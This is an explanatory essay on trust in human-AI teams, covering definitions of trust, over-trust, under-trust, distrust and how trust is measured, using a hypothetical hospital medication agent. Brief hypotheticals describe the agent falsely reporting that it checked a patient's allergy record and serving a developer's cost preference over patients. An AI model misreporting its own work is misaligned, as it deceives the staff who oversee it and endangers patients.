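# Trust as willingness to be vulnerable in human-AI teams: how distrust, over-trust and under-trust affect team effectiveness

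## Human-AI teams and the part trust plays in them

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents who share a goal and depend on one another's work. Researchers study trust in these teams closely and commonly define it as the willingness to rely on another party and be vulnerable to its actions. Trust matters because a team gets no benefit from an AI member that people ignore, and following it when it is wrong can do damage.

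Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, give the hypothetical example of a hospital team made up of nurses and an AI agent. The agent can retrieve a patient's records directly from a central system and recommend a treatment plan, while the nurses may be better at dealing with patients and making decisions about their health. If the agent suggests a medication, the nurses may accept a wrong suggestion and give the patient the wrong drug, reject a correct one, or not rely on the agent's suggestions at all, which in the extreme case means refusing to work with it. Ulfert and colleagues note that healthcare and aviation already have similar teams.

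### What makes it a team

Definitions of a human-AI team borrow heavily from older work on human teams. *Embracing Complexity* (Mathieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019), a review of ten years of research on team effectiveness, uses a definition by the psychologists Kozlowski and Ilgen. They define a team as two or more individuals within a larger organisation who interact, share at least one goal, hold different roles and depend on each other for their workflow and results. This dependence separates a team from people who merely work side by side. On the ward, the quality of the agent's recommendation depends on what the nurse recorded about the patient that morning, and the nurse then uses the recommendation to decide what to do next.

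The AI member must also have some autonomy. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, require partial or high self-governance over decision-making, adaptation or communication. An agent that notices a change in the patient's kidney values and proposes a lower dose without being asked would probably qualify, while an infusion pump that runs at whatever rate the nurse sets would not.

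Researchers have not agreed on exactly what counts as a human-AI team. McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* counts 76 empirical studies that met a fairly strict requirement that the AI agent have a unique role on the team and a significant degree of agency. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) found no consistent definition or terminology across several disciplines. Some researchers doubt that AI should count as a teammate at all. Schmutz and colleagues are more open to the idea, but still think many of the AI "team members" in experiments are better viewed as tools. The distinction matters because a finding about one person using a decision aid may not hold for a ward where several nurses and an AI agent depend on each other throughout a shift.

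### What counts as an effective team

The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) defines team effectiveness as a team's capacity to achieve its goals and objectives. According to the report, this capacity should improve the team's output and also benefit its members, for instance in their satisfaction and willingness to stay together. Mathieu and colleagues similarly distinguish tangible results (productivity, efficiency, quality) from the team's effects on its members. For the nursing team, quality might be the share of patients who get the right drug, and efficiency the time a medication round takes. Effectiveness also includes whether the nurses still want to work with each other and with the agent next month.

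Researchers place processes and shared states between what a team starts with and what it produces. Processes are what members do together, such as communicating or coordinating a handover. Shared states are what members come to think and feel in common. They include a common understanding of the task and team trust, which is members' trust in the team as a whole rather than in any single colleague. A broad definition of team effectiveness includes these processes and states as well as the results.

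If team effectiveness is defined broadly enough to include trust, a loss of trust lowers effectiveness by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it. The claim that misplaced trust harms teams is informative only if the harm appears in other outcomes, such as wrong doses or nurses who stop passing on what they know.

Mathieu and colleagues collect meta-analyses that pool many earlier studies of human-only teams. In these, trust within a team correlates at 0.29 with team performance and at 0.66 with attitudinal outcomes such as members' satisfaction. By the National Research Council's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large. Trust and performance share about 8 per cent of their variance (0.29 squared).

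That correlation is respectable for research of this sort, but it does not transfer easily to the ward. We cannot tell from it whether trust makes teams perform well or success makes them more trusting. It also relates performance to the amount of trust in a team without showing whether the members deserved that trust, which is the main question when one of them is an AI.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

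Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Researchers usually divide it into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ulfert and colleagues treat it as an objective property, so how good the agent on the ward is at choosing medication does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. The nurse's trust depends partly on how trustworthy she believes the agent to be, and she can be mistaken if her information is incomplete or wrong. For example, a nurse who has only seen the agent handle routine antibiotics has little idea how well it deals with rare drug interactions.

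The nurse relies on the agent when she uses or accepts what it puts forward. Reliance, unlike trust, is visible to an observer. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust and appropriate reliance are often confused, understandably, since trust makes people more likely to rely on an agent. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists other factors that affect reliance, including self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. A nurse who thinks poorly of the agent may still accept its suggestion at the end of a double shift because she has no time to look it up. Her colleague may think highly of the agent but ignore the suggestion because he is sure of his own answer.

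Relying on an AI can make sense even when it does the task worse than the person would. The National Academies committee takes this point from Chiou and Lee (2021), who argue that handing over a task frees attention for something more important. For example, when a patient's blood pressure is falling, a nurse is right to let the agent handle routine refills, even if she would handle them slightly better herself.

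Older research on automation uses different terms for failures of reliance. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas over-trust and under-trust describe an attitude that often, but not always, causes that behaviour.

### Over-trust, under-trust and distrust

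Over-trust is more trust than the AI's actual trustworthiness warrants, and under-trust is less, so neither can be identified from the amount of trust alone. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) also compare perceived with actual trustworthiness and, like most of the field, call trust calibrated when the two match. Distrust, by contrast, is the expectation that the AI will do harm or act against one's interests, and this expectation may or may not be accurate.

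| The nurse's attitude | The AI deserves high trust | The AI deserves low trust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Calibrated: she accepts suggestions that are nearly always right | Over-trust: she accepts suggestions that are often wrong |
| Low trust | Under-trust: she sets aside good suggestions | Calibrated: she checks or ignores suggestions that are often wrong |
| Distrust (she expects harm) | Unwarranted: she shuts out a useful colleague | Warranted if the AI really would do harm or work against her or her patients |

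Low trust in a poor AI is therefore not under-trust. Suppose one agent picks the right medication 97 times in 100 and another does so 60 times in 100. A nurse distrusts neither, but double-checks every suggestion from both as if it were a coin toss. She under-trusts the better agent, while her caution towards the worse one is about right. Because she behaves the same way towards both, a study has to establish how good the AI was before it can treat a low trust score or a low acceptance rate as evidence of under-trust.

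Lowering trust is not enough to correct over-trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that a lower willingness to rely would reduce over-trust but would also reduce reliance in general, including where it was appropriate. The nurse needs to hold back exactly when the agent is wrong, and being more cautious in general will not enable her to identify those cases.

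Distrust may be a separate attitude from trust, though related to it, rather than the low end of the same scale. The National Academies committee cites theoretical arguments and some empirical evidence for this, and recommends measuring distrust separately. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) goes further and describes "healthy distrust" as something people need alongside appropriate trust. The term's meaning varies across the literature. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), for example, applies "distrust" to drivers who keep control of a car although its automation could drive more safely and efficiently, which is under-trust in the terms of the table.

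### The claim, and what it rests on

Ulfert and colleagues connect this to results in a single sentence, writing that distrust, over-trust or under-trust "can critically hinder team effectiveness". Read strictly, the word "can" makes this a modest claim, because one ward where misplaced trust led to a serious error would make it true. A hospital considering an AI team member would also want to know how often each failure happens, how much harm it does, and whether changing the nurses' trust would prevent it.

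According to de Visser and colleagues, too much trust can make people complacent, which leads them to misuse the machine. Too little trust leads to inefficient monitoring and an unbalanced workload. Both mechanisms are plausible. On the ward, a nurse who trusts the agent too much might stop reading its suggestions before she signs them off, while one who trusts it too little might redo all of its work and fall behind with her patients.

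Ulfert and colleagues support the sentence less directly than its wording suggests. They cite two works. The first, by de Visser and colleagues, proposes a model of how trust between people and robots develops over long periods. De Visser and colleagues describe their concepts as theoretical and deliberately leave open how to measure trust. They do point to decades of research in industrial psychology, human factors and robotics on the harm caused by misplaced trust, so the claim has evidence behind it, but that evidence is in the research they cite. The second work, by Glikson and Woolley (2020), is a review of other people's research on trust in AI. Neither work is an experiment that changed the trust in a human-AI team and then measured what happened to the team.

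Such experiments were scarce when Ulfert and colleagues searched for work on mutual or team trust in human-AI teams. They found 186 articles and kept four, two of which were theoretical papers. The other two were experiments, and both measured trust by asking a single human member about it. Studies of one person's trust in one AI system are much more common, so any test of the claim has to rely on them.

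The link between well-calibrated trust and good results may also be loose. The National Academies committee reports conflicting findings on whether calibration improves performance and concludes that calibration alone is not sufficient. One explanation it quotes is that the person and the AI may make overlapping errors. If the nurse and the agent tend to misjudge the same difficult cases, it hardly matters whether she believes the agent or herself. Berretta and colleagues, summarizing the same National Academies work, list trust as only one of four conditions a human-AI team must meet to gain anything from the combination. People must also be able to anticipate what the AI will do, make accurate decisions with its output, and keep control of it.

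Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 and saw a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes. AI agents now carry out long tasks that the people responsible cannot fully check. Two decades ago, Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, to understand completely. A nurse can check one suggested dose against the patient's chart in a minute or so, but if an agent has revised forty patients' medication plans overnight, she will check a few and take the rest on trust.

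## Trust as the willingness to be vulnerable

Researchers who study trust in AI team members often use a definition that management scholars wrote for people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) developed it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to explain why one employee trusts another, at a time when American companies were replacing supervision with self-directed teams. They define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Lee and See (2004) called this the most widely used definition, and Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush (2023) still quote it almost unchanged for teams with an AI member in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*.

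### What the definition requires

Trust is between a specific trustor and trustee, such as one nurse and the medication agent on her ward. Some people are generally more trusting than others, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity and treat as one cause of trust in a particular party. The trustee must be an identifiable party that the trustor sees as acting with a will of its own. Mayer and colleagues argue that a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to.

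Trust requires the trustor to have in mind a particular action that matters to them. A nurse may trust an AI agent to spot a dangerous drug interaction but not to judge whether a frightened patient will swallow the tablets. Vulnerability means that she could lose something important if the agent fails.

Trust requires more than being able to predict the trustee. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, and this makes them less willing to speak up. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the agent sets doses too high for elderly patients can correct for the error, but she would not leave an elderly patient's dose to the agent.

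The clause about monitoring means that a trustor would be willing to be vulnerable even if she could not check, although she may still do so when she can. A nurse who has the patient's chart open but accepts the dose without looking at it may trust the agent as much as a colleague who has no chart to look at.

Trust in this sense also requires the trustor to know that something could go wrong. Mayer and colleagues take this from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished trust from confidence. Someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers carrying one, is confident, while someone who weighs the alternatives and accepts the chance of disappointment trusts. A new nurse on the ward might sign off every suggestion because it has never occurred to her that the agent makes mistakes. Under a strict reading of Luhmann's distinction, she does not trust the agent,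 although most people would probably call this over-trust. It seems more useful to count her as trusting, since the patient stands to lose just as much. But she needs a different remedy from a colleague who has weighed the risk and accepted it, because that colleague already knows that the agent makes mistakes and she would have to be told.

### From judging the trustee to taking the risk

Mayer and colleagues put trust in the middle of a causal chain. At the start are the trustor's perceptions of three qualities in the trustee:

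- Ability is the set of skills that lets the trustee get something done in a particular domain.
- Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Somebody who consistently pursues profit at any cost has principles, but most trustors would not call that integrity.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee wants to do the trustor good for reasons other than self-interest.

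A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee deciding whether to admit a mistake to a potential mentor. A mentor who is able and honest but not attached to the employee might use the admission for the company's benefit. A kind mentor with no political sense might mention it to the wrong person and damage the employee's career. They expect integrity to matter most early in the relationship, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the two get to know each other. The article is theoretical and presents no new data to test either proposition.

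The three perceptions, together with propensity, determine how willing the trustor is to be vulnerable. She takes a risk only when she acts on that willingness, which Mayer and colleagues call "risk taking in relationship". They propose that she acts when her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. This risk covers the possible gains and losses, but not her beliefs about the particular trustee.

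A nurse might accept the agent's paracetamol doses without checking them but calculate every insulin dose herself. She may trust the agent equally with both drugs but see more risk in insulin (a higher R), or she may think the agent is worse at insulin (a lower T). Her behaviour fits either explanation. Mayer and colleagues also give no common scale for T and R, so the inequality is more useful for reasoning about cases than for predicting them.

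The outcome feeds back into the start of the chain, the trustor's view of the trustee. A good outcome improves that view and a bad one worsens it, but the trustor has to decide which of the trustee's qualities to credit or blame. If the agent recommends penicillin for an allergic patient, the nurse might conclude that it is bad at handling allergies. If it also reported checking the allergy record when it had not, she has reason to doubt everything else it reports.

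### How other definitions differ

*Not So Different After All* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998) compared how several disciplines use the word "trust" and defined it as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behavior". Trust requires perceived risk and interdependence. According to Rousseau and colleagues, it can cause or result from acts such as cooperating and choices such as taking a risk, but it is not itself an act or a choice. Unlike the 1995 definition, theirs does not mention monitoring or a particular action expected of the other party. The word "or" is useful for anyone studying machines because it allows trust to rest on expected behaviour alone.

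Lee and See, writing about automation, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, willingness to be vulnerable is an intention. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, one step earlier, so that researchers would not mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for the effects of trust. Their definition also treats vulnerability as a feature of the trustor's situation rather than something she agrees to.

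Ulfert and colleagues use the shortest definition, a willingness "to rely on and be vulnerable to another party". It joins two phrases that Rousseau and colleagues had already found in use in 1998. On its own, the definition includes no expectation about how the other party will act.

That omission matters when people have no choice. Suppose a hospital routes every prescription through the agent and no longer has staff to do the work by hand. A nurse there relies on the agent all day but expects little from it. Mayer and colleagues would not infer trust from this, since they note that a lack of alternatives or strong outside control can produce cooperation without it. Rousseau and colleagues would find no positive expectation. Under the shortest wording, though, the nurse might qualify as trusting if going along with the system counts as willingness. The definition therefore needs to include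 the expectation, and a high rate of use in such a hospital is poor evidence of trust.

Conversely, people can trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust their automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Under all four wordings, these operators still trust the automation, because each wording describes trust as a state of mind. Some older definitions that Lee and See collect equate trust with the act of making oneself vulnerable. Under those definitions, the operators would stop trusting the automation whenever they were too busy to use it.

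Constant checking is harder to classify. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that the trustor is not taking the risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a way for a trustor to reduce the risk. Yet one nurse may check every dose because hospital rules demand it, and another because she expects the agent to slip, and an observer could not tell them apart. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that trust has no role when a person knows exactly what the other party will do. Checks rarely provide that much certainty, since a nurse who verifies each suggested dose still depends on the agent not to omit a drug it should have suggested.

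Tight control also makes trust harder to build. Mayer and colleagues warn that when an organisation controls people closely, others attribute their good conduct to the controls. People may draw the same inference about an AI team member. If separate software blocks every dangerous dose before it reaches the ward, the nurses learn that the combination is safe but little about the agent itself.

### Who stands to lose

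In the 1995 model, the person who trusts also bears the risk. On a ward, these are often different people. If the nurse accepts a wrong dose, the patient suffers the physical harm, the nurse may face a disciplinary hearing, and the doctor who reads the chart the next morning plans further treatment around a mistake.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about AI credit scoring. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate on a loan he deserves. Both are vulnerable to the score, but Jacovi and colleagues treat the applicant as a possible trustor only if he can choose whether to use the system. Hospital patients seldom have that choice and may not know that an AI agent is involved. They are vulnerable to the agent without trusting it, though they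 may trust the nurse or the hospital.

A nurse's willingness to be vulnerable is therefore partly a willingness to put someone else at risk. Mayer and colleagues do not discuss this, but their threshold suggests why it could matter. R is the risk as the trustor perceives it, so a nurse could trust the agent equally in two hospitals and still act differently. If she thinks mainly of the risk to herself, and the hospital never blames staff for following the agent, R will be low and she will accept suggestions that the patient would want her to question. If she expects blame for every error, she may check things that hardly need it.

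Some evidence suggests that responsibility affects how people delegate. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew that an automatic controller would take over, while others believed that another operator would, although the same controller was used in both cases. Trust was a stronger predictor of handing over control when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed human, the decision also depended on how participants thought others saw them, and those who thought they seemed untrustworthy handed over control more readily. The reason may be that operators feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a person. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, and controlling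 a pump is very different from working in a hospital.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that if participants lose nothing when the AI errs, and so are not vulnerable, asking them whether they trust it measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for research on whether people can interpret the decisions of language models. Only two or three involved tasks that take people real effort and in which a wrong answer could plausibly have a bad consequence.

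### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers would object to talk of trusting an AI agent at all. The objection goes back to Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from reliance. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who relies on a stool to hold her weight. If it collapses, she may be hurt and annoyed, but she has no reason to feel betrayed, because she never thought the stool had intentions. She would have reason to feel betrayed by a colleague who promised to check the allergy record and did not bother. Philosophers who defend the distinction sometimes appeal to what P. F. Strawson called the participant stance, in which people see one another as acting for reasons and hold one another responsible. On their view, trust is reliance on someone toward whom we take that stance, and a machine does not qualify for it.

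The psychologists' definitions partly support this. Mayer and colleagues' definition applies only to a trustee that seems to act with a will of its own. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, and that the most central elements of trust between people are loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which presuppose intentions.

One possible answer is that, in practice, people treat AI systems as if they had intentions, which is why Jacovi and colleagues think "reliance" is the wrong word. This describes the nurse's state of mind but does not show that it is appropriate, and Jacovi and colleagues agree that an AI has no real intent. However, the claim that misplaced trust harms teams depends on her state of mind, not on whether it is appropriate. A nurse who feels that the agent has let her down may stop consulting it, whether or not "betrayed" is the correct word.

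Jacovi and colleagues also propose an account of trust that doesn't require the machine to have motives. Building on the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, they argue that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, meaning a stated or implied behaviour that the system is supposed to maintain. A person trusts the system with respect to a contract if she believes it can keep that contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The system is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it can in fact keep it.

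Whether trust is warranted can depend on the contract, meaning what the system is trusted to do. For example, a system that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time does no better than chance, so nobody should trust it to be correct in general. But if an explanation shows that it is nearly always right about adults and nearly always wrong about children, a nurse can sensibly trust it with adults, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

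The account also distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust by what causes the trust. Trust is warranted if changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust. If a nurse trusts the agent because its screens look professional, she would trust it just as much if its suggestions got worse. Her trust is unwarranted even if the agent happens to be excellent. A person's trust can therefore match an AI's trustworthiness by luck, and she may find this out only when an update makes the AI worse.

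Still, contracts alone probably do not answer Baier, since a stool can also keep a contract to hold a person's weight. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish the AI by the intent that users attribute to it, which brings back the earlier problem. They add that a contract implies an obligation on the developer, a point Tielman and colleagues repeat, and a developer can betray people. Perhaps the most defensible position, then, is that the nurse relies on the agent and trusts the people who built it and brought it onto the ward. Jacovi and colleagues recognise trust in the developer but class it as trust between people and leave it out of their model. A practical difficulty is that few nurses know the developer or have seen any contract. It would also be hard to write an explicit contract for an agent that works through long, varied tasks.

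Some philosophers start from a different point than Baier. *Risk and Trust* (2012) sorts philosophical views of how risk and trust are related into three main families, one of which draws on Hobbes. On that view, to trust someone is to assess the risk in their expected behaviour in order to gain the benefits of cooperating. The view concerns other people, but it does not depend on betrayal, so it would extend to machines fairly easily.

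In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on the way people work with dogs to argue that people should see themselves as "handlers" of autonomous systems rather than users. Wood writes mainly about military AI, but also with medicine in mind. A handler works with a partner that acts on its own and is never wholly predictable, and the handler is responsible for the outcome. On this view, people can trust a machine without treating it as a moral equal. Wood admits that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. One weakness is that a handler gets to know a particular dog over years, whereas a hospital can replace the model behind its agent overnight.

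### Integrity and benevolence in a machine

Ability applies to an AI team member without much trouble, but integrity and benevolence are harder to apply. Lee and See suggest replacing ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers made it). Purpose can stand in for benevolence because automation reflects its designers' intentions, though it has none of its own.

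For the machines of 2004, integrity in this sense meant sound and understandable methods. Integrity can be taken more literally for an agent that reports on its own work. The nurse can ask whether it consulted the sources it lists, and whether it follows the hospital's protocol when unsupervised. Benevolence concerns whose interests the agent serves. If a developer tuned it to prefer cheap drugs, it might be highly able and entirely consistent, and still not serve the patient's interests.

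People seem to make a similar distinction in their judgements. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how people use words related to trust. The words fell into four groups (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical), which formed two broader kinds of trust, performance and moral. With machines, people tend to care more about performance.

Wood's military example shows why ranking systems on a single scale of trustworthiness can be a mistake. One targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them very reliably but ignore nearby civilians. Another might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Wood adds that peacekeepers and soldiers in open war could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether the same drone is trustworthy.

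A person can under-trust an AI agent in one respect and over-trust it in another. A nurse, for example, might underestimate the agent's knowledge of pharmacology but overestimate its honesty about what it has checked. Tielman and colleagues note that many past studies of automation looked only at whether a system could do its job. We can learn little from such studies about misplaced trust in an AI member's integrity or purpose.

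People may have faith in automation before they have seen how it performs. Between people, trust often begins with reliable behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other's motives. Lee and See cite work by Muir and Moray in which this order was reversed. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. An enthusiastic briefing about a hospital's new agent could have the same effect on nurses before they have seen any of its suggestions.

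### Tool or teammate

The dispute over trust and reliance overlaps with the dispute over whether an AI member is a tool or a teammate. Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing between the two by adding categories. *"Collaborating" with AI*, for instance, considers technology as a tool and as a medium, then proposes a third view, as a counterpart within a larger system of work.

*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a November 2026 conference paper by ten researchers, takes a different approach. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary by the German research centre RC Trust, the paper argues that the debate mixes up three questions, namely what a system can do, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have. The answers can differ for the same system. The agent on the ward may draft treatment plans unprompted, as a colleague would, and the night staff may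 talk about it as one of the team, but the hospital can still insist that a human answers for every dose.

Much of the argument about trusting machines seems easier to resolve once we see that Baier's distinction, as its defenders use it, concerns whom people may hold responsible, while the definitions of Mayer, Rousseau, and Lee and See describe a person's state of mind. A nurse can therefore trust an agent in this second sense even if nobody could sensibly blame it.

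Trouble is more likely when the answers differ and nobody notices. According to RC Trust, a system that communicates naturally and volunteers suggestions may lead people to treat it as a social partner, whatever its official role. A nurse who sees the agent as a colleague might assume that it shares responsibility for the dose and check less carefully, even though the hospital's rules make her solely responsible. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so how often this happens and whether it leads to more errors remain untested.

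## How trust in an AI member is measured

Trust is a state of mind, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They can ask people about it in a questionnaire or infer it from what people do with the AI's output. The two methods sometimes produce opposite results for the same person.

### Asking people

One of the most common questionnaires for measuring trust in machines is a twelve-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement, usually from 1 to 7. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces the wording. Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Others are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". The scale mixes judgements of trustworthiness with feelings, and none of its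 items measures what the respondent would be willing to leave to the system.

Researchers often reverse the scores on the negative items and combine all twelve items into one number, although distrust may be a separate attitude, not just low trust. People with different views of the AI can also get similar combined scores. One nurse might find the medication agent honest but often wrong, while another finds it accurate but suspects that it favours cheap drugs, and both could score near the middle of the scale.

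Scales derived from Mayer and colleagues' model measure trustworthiness and trust separately. Some items cover the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and others the respondent's willingness to be vulnerable. On the ward, a willingness item might read, "I would let the agent set my patient's insulin dose even if I could not check it." A nurse could rate the agent as highly able and still disagree with this item. The willingness items are closest to the definition of trust, but they originally referred to managers, so researchers have to reword them for an AI.

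Researchers often reword trust questionnaires but seldom test the new versions. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers with experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. Thirty-two of the papers used questionnaires with several items, drawing on 21 different questionnaires in total. Jian's scale appeared in eleven papers and Mayer's in three. Nineteen of the 32 papers altered the original questionnaire, and none validated the altered version. Another 24 papers relied on a single question, such as how much the participant trusted an algorithm's predictions about speed daters. A single question is quick to answer, but it leaves each respondent to decide what "trust" means. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites research on robots in which people understood the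 same survey words differently.

Established trust scales may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* compared Jian's scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and found them only weakly related. Two experiments could reach different conclusions about trust only because they used different questionnaires.

A good scale should also be sensitive, meaning that scores fall when the AI gets worse. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues tested Jian's scale and a three-item short version with current AI applications. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

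*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines whether such scales work as well in teams. The study was motivated by the concern that existing surveys, written to measure trust in people or in automation, may miss what is specific to teams with autonomous agents. For example, no item on Jian's scale covers whether the agent tells the right colleague about a change in treatment. If the agent became worse at this, the nurses' scores might hardly change.

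### Watching what they do

Researchers who record behaviour have several options, and each kind of behaviour can have causes other than trust.

| What the researcher records | Taken as a sign of high trust | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | The nurse accepts most suggestions | She had already reached the same answer |
| Answers changed after advice | She often switches to the agent's answer | Her first answer was a guess |
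| Checks | She rarely looks anything up | Checking takes too long |
| Time before accepting | She accepts quickly | The case is easy |
| Money or points handed over | She gives the system a large share | She is generous, or enjoys a gamble |

For this reason Vereschak and colleagues recommend the term "trust-related behavioral measures" rather than "behavioral trust measures".

The timing of the advice affects what a researcher can record. In the most common design, participants see the AI's recommendation at once and accept or reject it. In 14 of the reviewed papers, they answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Suppose a nurse chooses doses for 50 patients in this way. The AI agrees with her on 40, and she switches to its answer on six of the other ten, or 60 per cent. Her final doses match the AI's in 46 of the 50 cases, or 92 per cent. The 60 per cent figure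 is a better measure of the AI's influence on her, because the 92 per cent consists mostly of cases where they agreed from the start. However, real advisers seldom wait until a decision has been made before giving advice.

Neither percentage shows whether she was right to defer to the AI. Formulas for appropriate reliance start from whether the AI's advice was correct, but only four of the 25 papers that recorded behaviour considered this.

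Some researchers have looked for bodily signs of trust, such as heart rate variability or sweating. In the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, neither was related to trust. Both respond to stress, and a nurse on a busy ward may be stressed for reasons unrelated to the AI. Gaze and movement may be more promising for robots, because a robot's teammates share a physical space with it. Webb and Hunt propose tracking how closely people and robots synchronise their movements during a mission, so that the robot can adjust its behaviour without anyone having to stop and complete a questionnaire.

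### When the two disagree

A nurse working alone on a night shift might receive 40 suggestions from the agent. Checking each one would take three minutes, so checking them all would take two hours, which she does not have. She might accept all 40 but, in the morning, rate "I can trust the system" at 2 out of 7.

The staff member's questionnaire shows low trust, while her activity log looks like complete trust. Both are accurate, but the log measures her reliance on the agent rather than her trust in it. A hospital that looked only at the log might diagnose over-trust and send her on a course about the agent's mistakes, but she already expects mistakes and needs either more time or fewer suggestions to deal with.

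In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform four tasks at once in a flight simulator. The aviators could hand over each task to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and they filled in Jian's trust scale after each trial. Their scores did not predict how much they used the automation. When their workload was higher, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on. With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, but it suggests that workload can affect use more than trust scores would lead us to expect.

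People can also have social reasons to rely on an AI they do not trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but often turned to AI instead, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them for asking. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the students' reliance was self-reported rather than logged. Still, a nurse who feels foolish asking a senior colleague might likewise use the agent to avoid being judged.

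Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from such mismatches that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. That seems right, but the questionnaires are still worth keeping. A log can show which wrong doses got through last night, but someone has to ask the nurse why they got through and whether she would behave differently with one more colleague on the ward.

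### Something to lose

Jacovi and colleagues' objection to studies with nothing at stake applies to both kinds of measure. Suppose a study pays volunteers a flat fee to judge 30 X-rays with an AI's help. Checking the AI's answers takes effort, and mistakes have no consequences for the volunteers. A volunteer who thinks poorly of the AI may still accept every answer to finish sooner, so her acceptance rate is weak evidence of her trust. Her questionnaire may show how accurate she thinks the AI is, but not how much she would risk by relying on it.

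*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out requirements for trust experiments. Participants must face a real downside if their trust is misplaced, and they must know about it. Researchers who measure trust through behaviour must also give participants some reason to rely on the machine. Those testing a way to improve trust should vary how trustworthy the machine is, because otherwise they can't tell whether trust has become better calibrated or has simply increased. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) also criticises experiments for not explicitly building in risk.

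Vereschak and colleagues found no element of vulnerability in 12 of the studies they reviewed. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real consequences, most often money and occasionally a delay or extra work after a wrong decision. Far more used virtual consequences, such as lost points or a simulated car crash. These can work if participants become absorbed in the task, but participants often may not. Those in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

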